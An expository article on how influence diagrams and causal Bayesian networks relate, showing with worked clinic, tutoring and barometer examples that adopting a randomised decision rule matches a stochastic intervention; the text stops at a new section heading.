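# Randomised strategies at decision nodes as causal interventions: influence diagrams and causal Bayesian networks

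## Influence diagrams, causal Bayesian networks and interventions

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem that shows what is uncertain, what someone has to choose, what they know when choosing, and what they value. A causal Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities in which the arrows run from causes to effects. Analysts use it to predict what will happen if somebody changes one of those quantities from outside. Decision analysts devised influence diagrams in the 1970s to advise clients. Computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers developed causal networks in the early 1990s to draw causal conclusions from data.

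Influence diagrams and causal Bayesian networks share most of their mathematics but treat decisions differently. In a causal Bayesian network, every variable has a probability distribution, and an intervention is a change from outside that overrides some of these distributions. The decisions in an influence diagram have no probabilities until the decision-maker adopts a strategy. This strategy can be random, as when a hospital running a trial assigns treatments by lot or a shop testing its prices draws them from a distribution. Adopting a random strategy looks much like intervening on a causal network. If the two are equivalent, methods for predicting the effects of interventions also work for strategies.

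### A treatment decision

Suppose a doctor sees patients with an illness that is either mild (S = 0) or severe (S = 1). Four patients in ten are severe cases, so P(S = 1) = 0.4. The doctor examines the patient, learns S, and then withholds the treatment (D = 0) or gives it (D = 1). Afterwards the patient recovers (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0), and the chance of recovery depends on both severity and treatment:

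| Chance of recovery | No treatment (D = 0) | Treatment (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness (S = 0) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Severe illness (S = 1) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Treatment raises a severe patient's chances by 40 percentage points and a mild patient's by only 10. These numbers don't specify how the doctor decides whom to treat. Suppose the clinic's records show that the doctor treated 90 percent of severe patients and 10 percent of mild ones.

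### Bayesian networks and d-separation

A Bayesian network consists of a directed acyclic graph and a set of probability tables. The graph has a node for each variable, and no route along its arrows ever leads back to its start. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and each variable has a table giving its conditional distribution for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the tables gives the joint distribution of all the variables, which is the network's factorisation:

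P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ. In the clinic, arrows run from S to D, from S to Y and from D to Y, so P(s, d, y) = P(s) × P(d | s) × P(y | s, d). The probability that a patient is severely ill, receives the treatment and recovers is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.216. Adding the four products in which the patient recovers gives an overall recovery rate of 0.71 under the doctor's habit.

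An arrow permits a direct dependence and a missing arrow rules one out, so most of a network's assumptions lie in its missing arrows. The clinic's graph has no missing arrows, so it can fit any joint distribution over its three variables. In larger graphs, missing arrows matter. Analysts use a graphical test called d-separation to find out which variables are independent, and after which observations. The test is based on three small patterns, and Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives an everyday example of each.

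In a chain, A → B → C, information passes from A to C through B, and observing B stops it. Shachter's example is a stock's value yesterday, today and tomorrow. If the graph has no direct arrow from yesterday's value to tomorrow's, anyone who knows today's value learns nothing more about tomorrow's from yesterday's.

In a fork, A ← B → C, two variables share a parent. For example, a spun coin often lands on one side more than the other, and this bias is a shared parent of the results of repeated spins. An observer can use early spins to predict later ones, but only because they are evidence about the bias, so they would not help someone who already knew it.

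In a collider, A → B ← C, by contrast, observing B creates a dependence between A and C that did not exist before. A cold and a cat allergy are unrelated, but both can cause sneezing. Once a visitor to a friend's house starts sneezing, evidence for the allergy makes the cold less likely.

The general rule, d-separation, combines these patterns. A path is any sequence of neighbouring nodes, whichever way the arrows point. A set of observed variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z. Verma and Pearl, in *Causal Networks* (a conference paper of 1988, online since 2013), proved that the test is sound, meaning that the factorisation guarantees every independence found by the test. The visitor's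 story gives an example with a longer path, in which scratched furniture suggests a cat. The scratches and the cold are independent before any sneezing, dependent after a sneeze, and independent again if the visitor then sees the cat.

Variables that are not d-separated may be dependent, but need not be. Shachter describes a contest that awards a prize if two fair coins match. Each coin has an arrow to the prize, yet seeing only one coin leaves the chance of winning at one half.

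Friedman's 1956 model of contract bidding, which was accepted for years, implied that a firm that knows its own bid learns nothing more about a contract's value from its rivals' bids. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell found that this independence assumption was wrong. According to Shachter, the error had cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars in Gulf Coast leases. The 1971 model was a fork, with the contract's value as the common parent of all the bids, so winning is evidence that the winner bid too high.

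### Causal Bayesian networks and the do-operator

Nothing so far requires the arrows to run from causes to effects. The clinic's joint distribution also factorises as P(y) × P(d | y) × P(s | d, y), with arrows from recovery to treatment and severity. This graph gives the same probabilities, but it makes no sense as an account of what would happen if someone changed the treatment. In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows also determine how the distribution changes when someone sets variables from outside.

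The simplest such change is a hard intervention. It forces a variable X to a constant x, whatever its parents' values, and the notation for it is do(X = x). On the graph, the analyst deletes every arrow into X. In the factorisation, the analyst strikes out the factor for X and keeps all the others:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except X

This formula holds for values that agree with X = x, and any other combination has probability zero. It is called the truncated factorisation, and it extends to several variables by deleting one factor for each. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) use it to define a causal network as one whose graph and remaining tables stay correct under every hard intervention on every set of variables.

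Applied to the clinic, the formula removes the doctor's habit P(d | s) and leaves P(s) × P(y | s, d). Summing over severity gives

P(Y = 1 | do(D = 1)) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78

P(Y = 1 | do(D = 0)) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

So treating everyone would raise the recovery rate by 22 percentage points over treating no one. Yet the treatment appears harmful in the clinic's records, where 64 percent of treated patients recovered (0.27 / 0.42), compared with 76 percent of untreated patients (0.44 / 0.58). This is because of the fork D ← S → Y: the doctor mostly treats severe cases, who make up 86 percent of the treated group and 7 percent of the untreated group. Conditioning on D = 1 selects a group of mostly very ill patients without changing how the clinic assigns treatment. The intervention do(D = 1) does change how patients come to be treated, but not the mix of severity.

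Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, work through a similar reversal with figures for 700 patients. With gender as a common cause of taking a drug and recovering, they find a recovery rate of 83.2 percent if everyone took the drug and 78.2 percent if nobody did, although the pooled figures suggest that the drug hurts. They then replace gender with the patient's blood pressure after treatment. Gender affected who took the drug, but the drug affects blood pressure, so the pooled comparison becomes the right one. The data alone cannot show which analysis is right. That depends on the direction of the arrow between the drug and the third variable, which the person drawing the graph has to supply.

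Confounding tends to arise when the person choosing a treatment responds to circumstances. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) opens with an example from the statistician William Cochran about soil fumigants and oat yields. The farmers insist on deciding for themselves which plots to fumigate, and they base their decision on last year's population of eelworms, a crop pest, which nobody else has measured. Comparing fumigated and unfumigated plots therefore mixes the effect of the fumigant with the farmers' reasons for applying it.

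Using the do-operator also means assuming that the action affects other variables only through the variable it sets. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell mention that a patient who has to take a drug against their religious objections may fare differently from one who was merely assigned it. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, give the example of a gift of stolen money. The gift makes the recipient wealthy, but it also directly affects their happiness if they know where the money came from and mind, so it is not a clean intervention on wealth. Heckerman and Shachter object that recognising a clean intervention already requires knowledge of causes, which makes interventions a poor starting point for defining cause. Their objection concerns definitions and does not change the calculations, but in practice a modeller should ask what else the real action would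 disturb before writing do(X = x) for it.

### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram adds decision nodes and utility nodes to a Bayesian network. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2011), in *A review of representation issues and modeling challenges with influence diagrams*, give the standard conventions. Ovals are chance nodes, which stand for uncertain quantities and have probability tables, as in a Bayesian network. Rectangles are decision nodes, each with a list of options and no probabilities. Diamonds are utility nodes, which score the outcomes by the decision maker's preferences.

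The meaning of an arrow depends on where it ends. An arrow into a chance node marks probabilistic dependence, and an arrow into a utility node shows that the score is a function of the variable at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the decision maker will know the value of the variable at its tail when choosing. If the doctor had to decide before the examination, the only change to the diagram would be the removal of the arrow from S to D.

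A decision rule describes how the decision maker uses that information. Formally it is a conditional distribution π(d | s) over the options, one distribution for each thing the decision maker might observe. A rule is pure if it always puts probability one on a single option, and otherwise it is randomised. All of one agent's decision rules together make up the agent's policy, or strategy. Once a policy is in place every node has a distribution, and the expected utility follows by multiplying and adding. For the clinic, let U be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Then

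EU(π) = the sum, over all s and d, of P(s) × π(d | s) × P(Y = 1 | s, d)

The doctor has four pure rules. Treating nobody yields 0.56, treating only mild cases 0.62, treating only severe cases 0.72, and treating everyone 0.78. The best rule ignores the examination, because treatment helps everybody and carries no penalty in this scoring. If each treatment carried a penalty of 0.2 units of utility, treating only severe cases would be best, with 0.64 against 0.58 for treating everyone, and the information link would be useful because the best rule would depend on the examination.

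When there is more than one decision, earlier choices can determine what information is available for later ones. Bielza and colleagues discuss an electricity company that can build a conventional reactor, an advanced one or none, and can first spend $1 billion on testing the advanced design's components. The conventional reactor has an expected profit of $7.76 billion. The advanced one is riskier but more profitable if it works, and its expected profit is about $5.5 billion if the company builds it untested. The optimal strategy is to test, then build the advanced reactor if the result is excellent and the conventional one otherwise. Its expected profit is $8.13 billion after the cost of the test. The strategy has a rule for each decision, and the rule for building specifies a choice for each possible test result. Influence diagrams usually assume "no forgetting", meaning that the company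 remembers its earlier choices and observations when it makes later decisions.

The definitions have changed little. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026) still gives a conditional distribution for every variable except the decisions, and a policy supplies the distributions for those.

### Two separate histories

The first influence diagrams came out of work in 1973 at the Stanford Research Institute, where analysts were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which wanted to know what its information was worth. The usual tool was a decision tree, which has a branch for every option and outcome. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, the region had too many scenarios for a tree, and the diagrams began as a way to get smaller trees that needed fewer probability judgements. Bielza and colleagues credit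 Miller with inventing the notation and Howard with the name.

Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams*, the paper that made the method known, circulated as a technical report from 1981, and readers had to track down copies until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005 (Horvitz, 2005, *From the Guest Editor*). Smith (1989), in *Influence Diagrams for Statistical Modelling*, put its results on a rigorous basis by deriving them from the properties of conditional independence. By then, research on automated reasoning had largely moved to Bayesian networks. Pearl, who did much to develop these networks, explains in *Influence Diagrams: Historical and Personal Perspectives* that the original diagrams had no formal account of how to read independencies off the graph or how to compute with it efficiently.

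The causal reading of such graphs has roots in economics. In his 1995 paper, Pearl traces the idea of an intervention as "wiping out" an equation to Strotz and Wold in 1960. He notes that the truncated factorisation also follows from a formula that the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986, and from the Manipulation Theorem of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, who worked out how interventions change a graph in their 1993 book. Pearl wrote set(X = x) at the time, and do(X = x) came later. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines took the notion of cause as given, while Pearl began with mechanisms. In his account, each variable is a function of its parents and a random disturbance, and an intervention replaces one function and leaves the others unchanged.

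Decision analysts had long modelled the effects of actions, but for years they would not use the word "cause". In *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994, online since 2013), Heckerman and Shachter attribute this mainly to the lack of a precise definition. The probabilities in an influence diagram were the decision maker's own beliefs, and an arrow between two chance nodes represented a connection between beliefs. The *Handbook of Decision Analysis* records that Howard came to prefer the word "relevance" to "influence". In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman call causality a long-standing "taboo" in their field, which they find ironic because so much of causal reasoning is basic to decision analysis.

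Heckerman and Shachter illustrate the need for a definition of causation with the correlation between smoking and lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer, taking it up makes a person more likely to fall ill. If instead a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke, taking up smoking makes no difference. Both explanations fit the same correlation, but a person deciding whether to smoke needs to know which is true. Heckerman and Shachter therefore defined causation in terms of decisions. Roughly, a set of variables causes an outcome if different choices can lead to different outcomes, but only through those variables. Researchers have since become less reluctant to describe influence diagrams in causal terms. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) describes them as representing both informational and causal relationships, though the builder of a particular diagram has to check whether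 its arrows are causal.

### One clinic, two graphs

The causal network for the clinic has three ovals, S, D and Y, with arrows S → D, S → Y and D → Y. Like the other nodes, D has a probability table, which describes the doctor's habit of treating with probability 0.1 if the illness is mild and 0.9 if it is severe. The influence diagram has the same nodes and arrows, plus an arrow from Y to a diamond for utility. D is now a rectangle, the arrow S → D is an information link, and D has no table until the doctor adopts a decision rule.

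That rule would have the same form as the missing table, with one probability of treating for each level of severity. We can describe what the doctor does in two ways. The rule may be the mechanism behind D, as much a part of the system as the illness, in which case nobody has intervened. Or the doctor may be intervening from outside the system by choosing the mechanism, as a hospital would by imposing a new protocol.

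The rule "treat everyone" is a hard intervention. It sets D to 1 whatever the severity S, and its expected utility of 0.78 is the recovery rate under do(D = 1). But most strategies are not constant. A doctor who treats nine in ten severe patients, chosen at random, still looks at S before acting, so the model must keep the arrow from S to D that a hard intervention would remove. It is less clear whether such a strategy is also an intervention.

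## Filling a decision node with a randomised strategy

Adopting a randomised rule is a stochastic intervention, which is more general than do(X = x). It replaces a variable's mechanism with a new conditional distribution that may depend on other variables, so the arrow from S to D can stay. Filling a decision node with a rule is the same operation. To check this numerically, suppose the doctor adopts a new rule of treating a random quarter of the mild patients and a random three quarters of the severe ones, so π(1 | S = 0) = 0.25 and π(1 | S = 1) = 0.75.

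### Matching the factors

In the influence diagram, the rule supplies the missing table for D, and multiplying all the tables gives the joint distribution

P(s, d, y; π) = P(s) × π(d | s) × P(y | s, d)

where "; π" marks a probability that holds while π is in force.

In the causal network, the analyst replaces the factor for the doctor's old habit, P(d | s), with π(d | s) and leaves the other two factors unchanged. This gives the same product as the influence diagram. The probability that a patient is severely ill, receives the treatment and recovers was 0.216 under the old habit and is 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.18 under the new rule.

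The argument works for graphs of any size. Hammond and colleagues give both formulas in general form. For an influence diagram under a policy,

P(v₁, …, vₙ; π) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over all variables except the decisions × the product of π(dⱼ | paⱼ) over all decisions

and for a causal network under an intervention I,

P(v₁, …, vₙ; I) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over all variables left alone × the product of I(xⱼ | pa*ⱼ) over all variables intervened on

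Here pa*ⱼ stands for the values of the variables that the new distribution depends on. Suppose the intervention acts on exactly the decision nodes, each imposed distribution is that node's decision rule, and the node's new parents are the variables with information links into it. The two formulas then have the same factors, so the joint distributions are equal.

Any stochastic intervention on a causal network can also be translated into a policy for an influence diagram. The influence diagram is formed by erasing the tables of the variables the intervention acts on and drawing information links to them from the variables that the new distributions use. In the notation of *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), where an arrow points from the new conditional distribution to the variable it governs, adopting the doctor's rule is written do(D ← π).

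The node's new parents can differ from its old ones. *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) describes a school where motivated students sign up for after-hours tutoring. The school considers making the tutoring compulsory for students with low grades and closing it to everyone else. Tutoring would then depend on past grades instead of motivation, so the graph would gain an arrow from grades to tutoring and lose the one from motivation. The only limit is that the new arrows must not create a loop, so a doctor, for example, can't make the treatment depend on whether the patient later recovers.

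Once the rule is in the product, it is the conditional distribution of D, as *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2013) notes for strategies in general. In the clinic example, the recovery probabilities add up to one, so summing the product over y leaves P(s) × π(d | s). Dividing by P(s) then gives π(d | s).

The source of the randomness also matters. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines a policy as a function of what the agent observes and a random input that is independent of all the other random inputs in the model. For example, the doctor could draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each patient, treating mild patients if it is below 0.25 and severe ones if it is below 0.75. A doctor who decides on a hunch might treat the same percentages. But if the hunch is based partly on signs of frailty that the model omits, the treated and untreated patients will differ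 in frailty as well as severity, and the factor P(y | s, d) will no longer be right.

### Hard interventions as constant rules

The rule "treat everyone" sets π(1 | s) = 1 for both levels of severity. The product is then zero when d = 0 and P(s) × P(y | s, 1) when d = 1, which is the truncated factorisation for do(D = 1). In general, do(D = d) is the rule that assigns probability 1 to d, whatever the agent observes. Since this rule ignores S, the analyst can delete the arrow from S to D without changing the joint distribution.

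Correa and Bareinboim distinguish four types of intervention, as do Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2006, online since 2012). Three of the types correspond to kinds of decision rule, and the fourth, "idle", leaves the system as it is.

| Intervention | Decision rule | Example in the clinic | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | None, the old habit continues | Treat 10% of mild and 90% of severe patients | 0.71 |
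| Hard | Pure and constant | Treat everyone | 0.78 |
| Conditional | Pure, but depends on what the agent observes | Treat only severe patients | 0.72 |
| Stochastic | Randomised | Treat 25% of mild and 75% of severe patients | 0.695 |

### The recovery rate under a randomised rule

In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994, online since 2013), Pearl derives the effect of a stochastic policy from the effects of hard interventions. The derivation has three steps when applied to the clinic.

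1. Split the patients by severity. The recovery rate is the sum over s of P(s; π) × P(y | s; π).
2. Replace P(s; π) with P(s). Severity is not downstream of treatment, so no treatment rule can change how many patients are severely ill.
3. Within each level of severity, treat the rule as a lottery over hard interventions. With probability π(d | s) the doctor enforces do(D = d), and the patient then recovers with probability P(y | do(D = d), s).

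Putting these together gives the mixture formula:

P(y; π) = the sum, over all s and d, of P(s) × π(d | s) × P(y | do(D = d), s)

In the clinic, the last factor is the recovery table P(y | s, d), because S is the only parent of D. Once we know a patient's severity and treatment, the forecast is the same whether the treatment came from habit or from a new protocol. If the doctor's old habit had also depended on some unrecorded cause of recovery, the formula would still hold, but we couldn't read its last factor directly from the clinic's records.

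For the doctor's new rule, the calculation is:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Chance of recovery | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, treated | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Mild, untreated | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.360 |
| Severe, treated | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.180 |
| Severe, untreated | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.695 |

So 69.5 percent of patients recover under the rule, compared with 78 percent under do(D = 1) and 56 percent under do(D = 0). If each treatment reduces utility by 0.2, the rule's expected utility is 0.695 − 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.605.

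Mixing the two hard interventions according to the rule's overall treatment rate of 45 percent gives a recovery rate of 0.45 × 0.78 + 0.55 × 0.56 = 0.659, which is 3.6 percentage points too low. Treatment raises the recovery rate by 22 points in a typical mix of patients, but by an average of 30 points among those treated under this rule, because two thirds of them are severe cases, who benefit more. The figure of 0.659 is correct for a lottery that treats 45 percent of patients regardless of severity. In general, the analyst can average over hard interventions using the overall treatment rate only if the rule does not depend on anything that alters the treatment's effect.

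A strategy with several decisions replaces several factors, and what the agent observes before a later decision may depend on an earlier one. Didelez and colleagues consider a first treatment X fixed at x, followed by an observation V and then a second treatment Z chosen at random by a rule based on V. The recovery rate is

P(y; x, π) = the sum, over all v and z, of P(v | x) × π(z | v) × P(y | x, v, z)

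Suppose that 30 percent of patients still have a fever after taking a first drug, compared with 50 percent of those who don't take it. Everyone takes it, and the doctor then gives a second drug to 80 percent of the feverish patients and 20 percent of the others. Patients without a fever recover 90 percent of the time, with or without the second drug. Feverish patients recover 70 percent of the time with it and 40 percent without it. The recovery rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.822. An analyst who used the 50 percent fever rate would wrongly get 0.77, because the weights for V (here, fever) must be its probabilities under the strategy, which gives everyone the first drug.

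### Conditioning on a randomised decision

Under the new rule, 0.315 / 0.45 = 70 percent of treated patients recover, compared with 0.38 / 0.55, or about 69.1 percent, of untreated patients. From this comparison, the treatment seems to do almost nothing, although giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate by 22 points. Randomising has not removed the confounding, because the probability of treatment still depends on severity. Severe cases make up 67 percent of the treated group and 18 percent of the untreated group.

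Correa and Bareinboim point out that P(y; π) and P(y | d; π) are equal under a hard intervention. Under do(D = 1), for example, every patient has D = 1, so conditioning on D = 1 doesn't change the distribution of Y. Under a randomised rule the two usually differ, so the analyst has to specify which one they mean.

Now suppose the doctor tosses a fair coin for each patient and ignores severity. Then π(d | s) = 0.5 for every s, and the joint distribution is P(s) × 0.5 × P(y | s, d). Conditioning on D = d means dividing by the probability of d, which is also 0.5, and this leaves P(s) × P(y | s, d). That is the truncated factorisation again, so

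P(y | D = d; coin) = P(y | do(D = d))

The treated patients recover at a rate of 0.78 and the untreated at 0.56, and the difference of 0.22 is the full effect of treatment. This is why randomised experiments work. As Correa and Bareinboim put it, the experimenter implements a stochastic intervention and then conditions on its result. The coin can be biased, as long as each option has some chance of being chosen and the choice does not depend on anything else that affects the outcome.

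Choosing by coin toss also stops unrecorded causes from influencing the decision. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe physicians who choose between treatments A and B partly by the patient's age, which also affects recovery but is missing from the data. Ages are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. The physicians give A to everyone at 0.8 or above and B to the rest. Patients on A recover if their age is below 0.4, and patients on B recover only if it is below a lower cut-off, say 0.3. In the records, nobody on A recovers and 37.5 percent of those on B do. Yet A is the better treatment, because 40 percent of patients would recover if everyone took it, against 30 percent for B. Assigning treatments by coin toss would reveal these rates.

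The same example shows that the recovery rate can change even when a rule gives each treatment to the same percentage of patients as before. The physicians give B to 80 percent of patients, and 30 percent of all patients recover. If a lottery gave B to 80 percent of patients at random, 32 percent would recover, because some of the younger patients would now get A.

A doctor who wants the odds of treatment to depend on severity can still learn the treatment's effect by comparing patients within each level of severity. Under the 25/75 rule, mild patients recover at a rate of 0.9 if treated and 0.8 if untreated, and severe patients at 0.6 if treated and 0.2 if untreated. Weighting these rates by the shares of mild and severe patients, 0.6 and 0.4, gives the overall recovery rates of 0.78 with treatment and 0.56 without.

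### A blank node has no mechanism to override

Although the formulas match, an intervention overrides an existing mechanism, while filling a blank decision node supplies one where there was none. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, gives the example of someone with a headache who is wondering whether to take two aspirins. The choice has no probability distribution, because it is up to the person choosing. That person needs a distribution for how long the headache will last under each option.

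Bareinboim and colleagues draw a similar contrast. The standard models in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error, leave the agent's actions unspecified. Structural causal models, which describe each variable as a function of its causes, include a "natural regime" in which a physician, a manager or gravity already determines the values of the action variables.

The definition of an intervention doesn't strictly apply to a blank node, since there is no factor to remove. Everitt and colleagues handle this by first using a policy to turn the influence diagram into an ordinary causal model, and only then intervening. Under this approach, adopting the policy is not itself an intervention.

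The analyst can make filling a decision node an intervention by first giving the node a default rule, π₀, and then replacing π₀ with π. Under the default, the joint distribution is P(s) × π₀(d | s) × P(y | s, d). The intervention replaces the middle factor with π(d | s). No other factor contains π₀, so the result is the same for every default. In the clinic, the recovery rate is 0.71 if the default is the doctor's old habit, 0.67 if it is a fair coin, and 0.56 if it is to treat nobody. After the switch to the 25/75 rule, the recovery rate is 0.695 in all three cases.

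Pearl also writes a hard intervention as the old joint distribution divided by the factor for the variable being set. If the default never treats anyone, this means dividing zero by zero for the treated patients. An analyst who has kept the separate tables can remove the factor directly, but the joint distribution alone does not contain the recovery rates under treatment. It is therefore safer to choose a default that gives every option a nonzero probability.

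Programmers have used such defaults for decades to solve influence diagrams with software written for Bayesian networks. Cooper, in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (1988, online since 2013), deletes the arrows into the decision node and gives each option any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Cooper also rescales the utility to serve as the probability of a yes-or-no variable. In one example the values run from −3 to 7, so a value v becomes (v + 3) / 10. The program enters the evidence, sets the decision to each option in turn and picks the option with the highest probability of "yes". In the example that probability is 0.51, which corresponds to an expected value of 2.1. The choice of default is "not critical", Cooper writes, because the program always fixes the decision before calculating anything. The method is legitimate because, as with the coin toss, a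 decision node with no arrows into it behaves like a lottery, so observing its value is equivalent to setting it.

Shachter and Peot, in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (1992), keep the information links, and their default has to give all options the same probability. Their program assumes a good outcome and computes which option is then most likely. In the clinic, with a fair coin as the default, 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 percent of mild patients are treated and recover, and 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent are untreated and recover, so the program correctly recommends treatment. With the doctor's old habit as the default, the figures are 9 and 72 percent, and the program would wrongly recommend withholding treatment. A default has no effect once the analyst replaces it, but it can distort any conclusion drawn before then. The program replaces the default with the best policy once it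 has found one, and this policy may be randomised if several options tie.

The modeller can also do without a default. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) defines Bayesian networks with "input nodes", which have values but no probabilities. For the clinic, such a network consists of two distributions, P(s) × P(y | s, 0) and P(s) × P(y | s, 1), and multiplying by π(d | s) gives the usual joint distribution. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) connects this to interventions by defining do(T) as an operation that turns T from an ordinary variable into an input node. An intervention then has two stages, removing the node's distribution and supplying a new one, and adopting a policy in an influence diagram requires only the second. However, an input node has no incoming arrows, so the modeller has to record separately what the agent will know when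 choosing.

Another option is a regime indicator, a non-random parent of D that determines which mechanism applies. Pearl's version has one setting for each hard intervention and an "idle" setting for no intervention. Didelez and colleagues add settings for conditional and random rules. Heckerman and Shachter treat the indicator as a decision whose options are to set the variable to one of its values or to do nothing. D then has a distribution in every regime, and the indicator, rather than D, has no probability distribution. A blank decision node corresponds to an indicator with no idle setting.

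Some questions require the idle setting, such as how much a new rule would improve on current practice. The 25/75 rule lowers the recovery rate by 1.5 percentage points compared with the doctor's old habit, but raises it by 2.5 points compared with a fair coin. Only the first comparison is relevant to the clinic, because the coin was only a placeholder.

Other interventions are defined as changes to existing behaviour. Correa and Bareinboim consider a policy that cuts smoking by 90 percent in each group of people under 21. Pearl describes actions that take effect only if some precondition holds and otherwise leave the old mechanism in place. The clinic might decide to halve the share of mild patients it treats. Starting from the doctor's habit, this means treating 5 percent of them, and 70.7 percent of all patients recover. Starting from a fair coin, it means treating 25 percent, and 65.5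 percent of all patients recover. For policies like these, the default has to describe what people actually do, which the modeller has to learn from records or from the people themselves.

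## Checking that the arrows are causal

Filling a decision node with a randomised strategy is equivalent to a stochastic intervention if the rest of the graph is a causal Bayesian network. Many influence diagrams don't meet this condition, because their builders drew the arrows between chance nodes in whichever direction made the probabilities easiest to assess. Such a diagram can still give the right value for every strategy, but it may be wrong about interventions on other variables.

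### A barometer drawn two ways

Suppose a sailor looks at a barometer before deciding whether to leave port. The chance of a storm is 0.3. The barometer reads low with probability 0.9 if a storm is coming and 0.2 if not. Sailing is worth 100 in calm weather and −200 in a storm, and staying in port is worth 0.

One analyst draws an arrow from the storm to the barometer and uses these probabilities as they stand. Another draws the arrow from the barometer to the storm and calculates new tables with Bayes' rule. The chance of a low reading is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. The chance of a storm is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66, after a low reading and 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05, after a high one. Both diagrams have an information link from the barometer to the decision, and both give the same joint distribution:

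| Weather and reading | Arrow from storm to barometer | Arrow from barometer to storm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, low | 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.41 × 0.659 | 0.27 |
| Storm, high | 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.59 × 0.051 | 0.03 |
| Calm, low | 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.41 × 0.341 | 0.14 |
| Calm, high | 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.59 × 0.949 | 0.56 |

Let h be the probability that the sailor leaves port after a high reading, and l the probability after a low one. Sailing after high readings contributes 0.56 × 100 − 0.03 × 200 = 50, and sailing after low readings contributes 0.14 × 100 − 0.27 × 200 = −40. So in both diagrams

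EU(π) = 50h − 40l

The best strategy, sailing only after a high reading, is worth 50. Always sailing is worth 10. Sailing after 90 percent of high readings and 20 percent of low ones is worth 45 − 8 = 37. Each strategy, pure or randomised, has the same value in both diagrams.

Suppose someone forces the needle to low. In the first diagram, the analyst deletes the barometer's table, and the chance of a storm stays at 0.3. In the second, the barometer has no parents, and deleting its table leaves the storm's table, which still depends on the reading. Under this diagram, holding the needle down would raise the chance of a storm to about 0.66. Pearl also uses a barometer to show that seeing a low reading and setting one are not equally informative about an incoming storm, though ordinary conditioning treats them alike.

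According to the second diagram, jamming the needle at high would reduce the chance of a storm to 0.05 and make sailing worth about 84.7 every time, an apparent gain of 34.7. In fact, storms would be as common as before, and a sailor who kept trusting the needle would always sail and average 10 instead of 50.

A better barometer would be worth buying. If the reading always matched the weather, the sailor would leave port only on calm days and average 0.7 × 100 = 70. This improvement replaces the barometer's mechanism instead of setting its reading to a fixed value. Shachter and Heckerman make the same point about a firm that sets its inventory using a forecast of demand. The firm learns nothing about real demand by forcing the forecast to "highest demand", so it should want to change how the forecast depends on demand. Their "value of control" is the most that a decision maker should pay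 for the best such dependence. An analyst can't represent the better barometer as an intervention on the barometer in the second barometer diagram, because making the reading depend on the storm would create a loop.

### Why strategies survive a reversed arrow

All the probabilities in an influence diagram are conditional on the decisions. When an analyst asks a doctor for the chance of recovery with treatment, the answer is a forecast of what would happen if the doctor chose to treat. An analyst can therefore redraw the arrows between chance nodes without changing the value of any strategy, as long as the information links and the joint distribution under each combination of options stay the same.

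An analyst can lose this protection by filling the tables with rates from old records. In the clinic, a table that used the recorded 64 percent for treatment instead of 78 percent would be wrong even at the decision node.

Arrows between chance nodes represent probabilistic dependence, which can occur without causation and can be absent where there is causation. In Heckerman and Shachter's first example, a person bets heads or tails on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half either way, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to winning, even though changing the bet on any toss would change whether the person wins. If the coin landed heads 60 percent of the time, the diagram would need the arrow because the chance of winning would depend on the bet.

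Their second example includes an arrow that does not represent a causal effect. A person decides whether to smoke and what to eat. For illustration, smoking affects only lung cancer, diet affects only cardiovascular health, and genes affect both conditions. Lung cancer is then a collider between smoking and genes. Among people with lung cancer, not having smoked is evidence of unfavourable genes, so it also changes the prediction of their cardiovascular health. If the analyst leaves genes out, the diagram needs arrows to cardiovascular health from both lung cancer and smoking, although smoking has no effect on cardiovascular health in this example.

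### Responsiveness and cause

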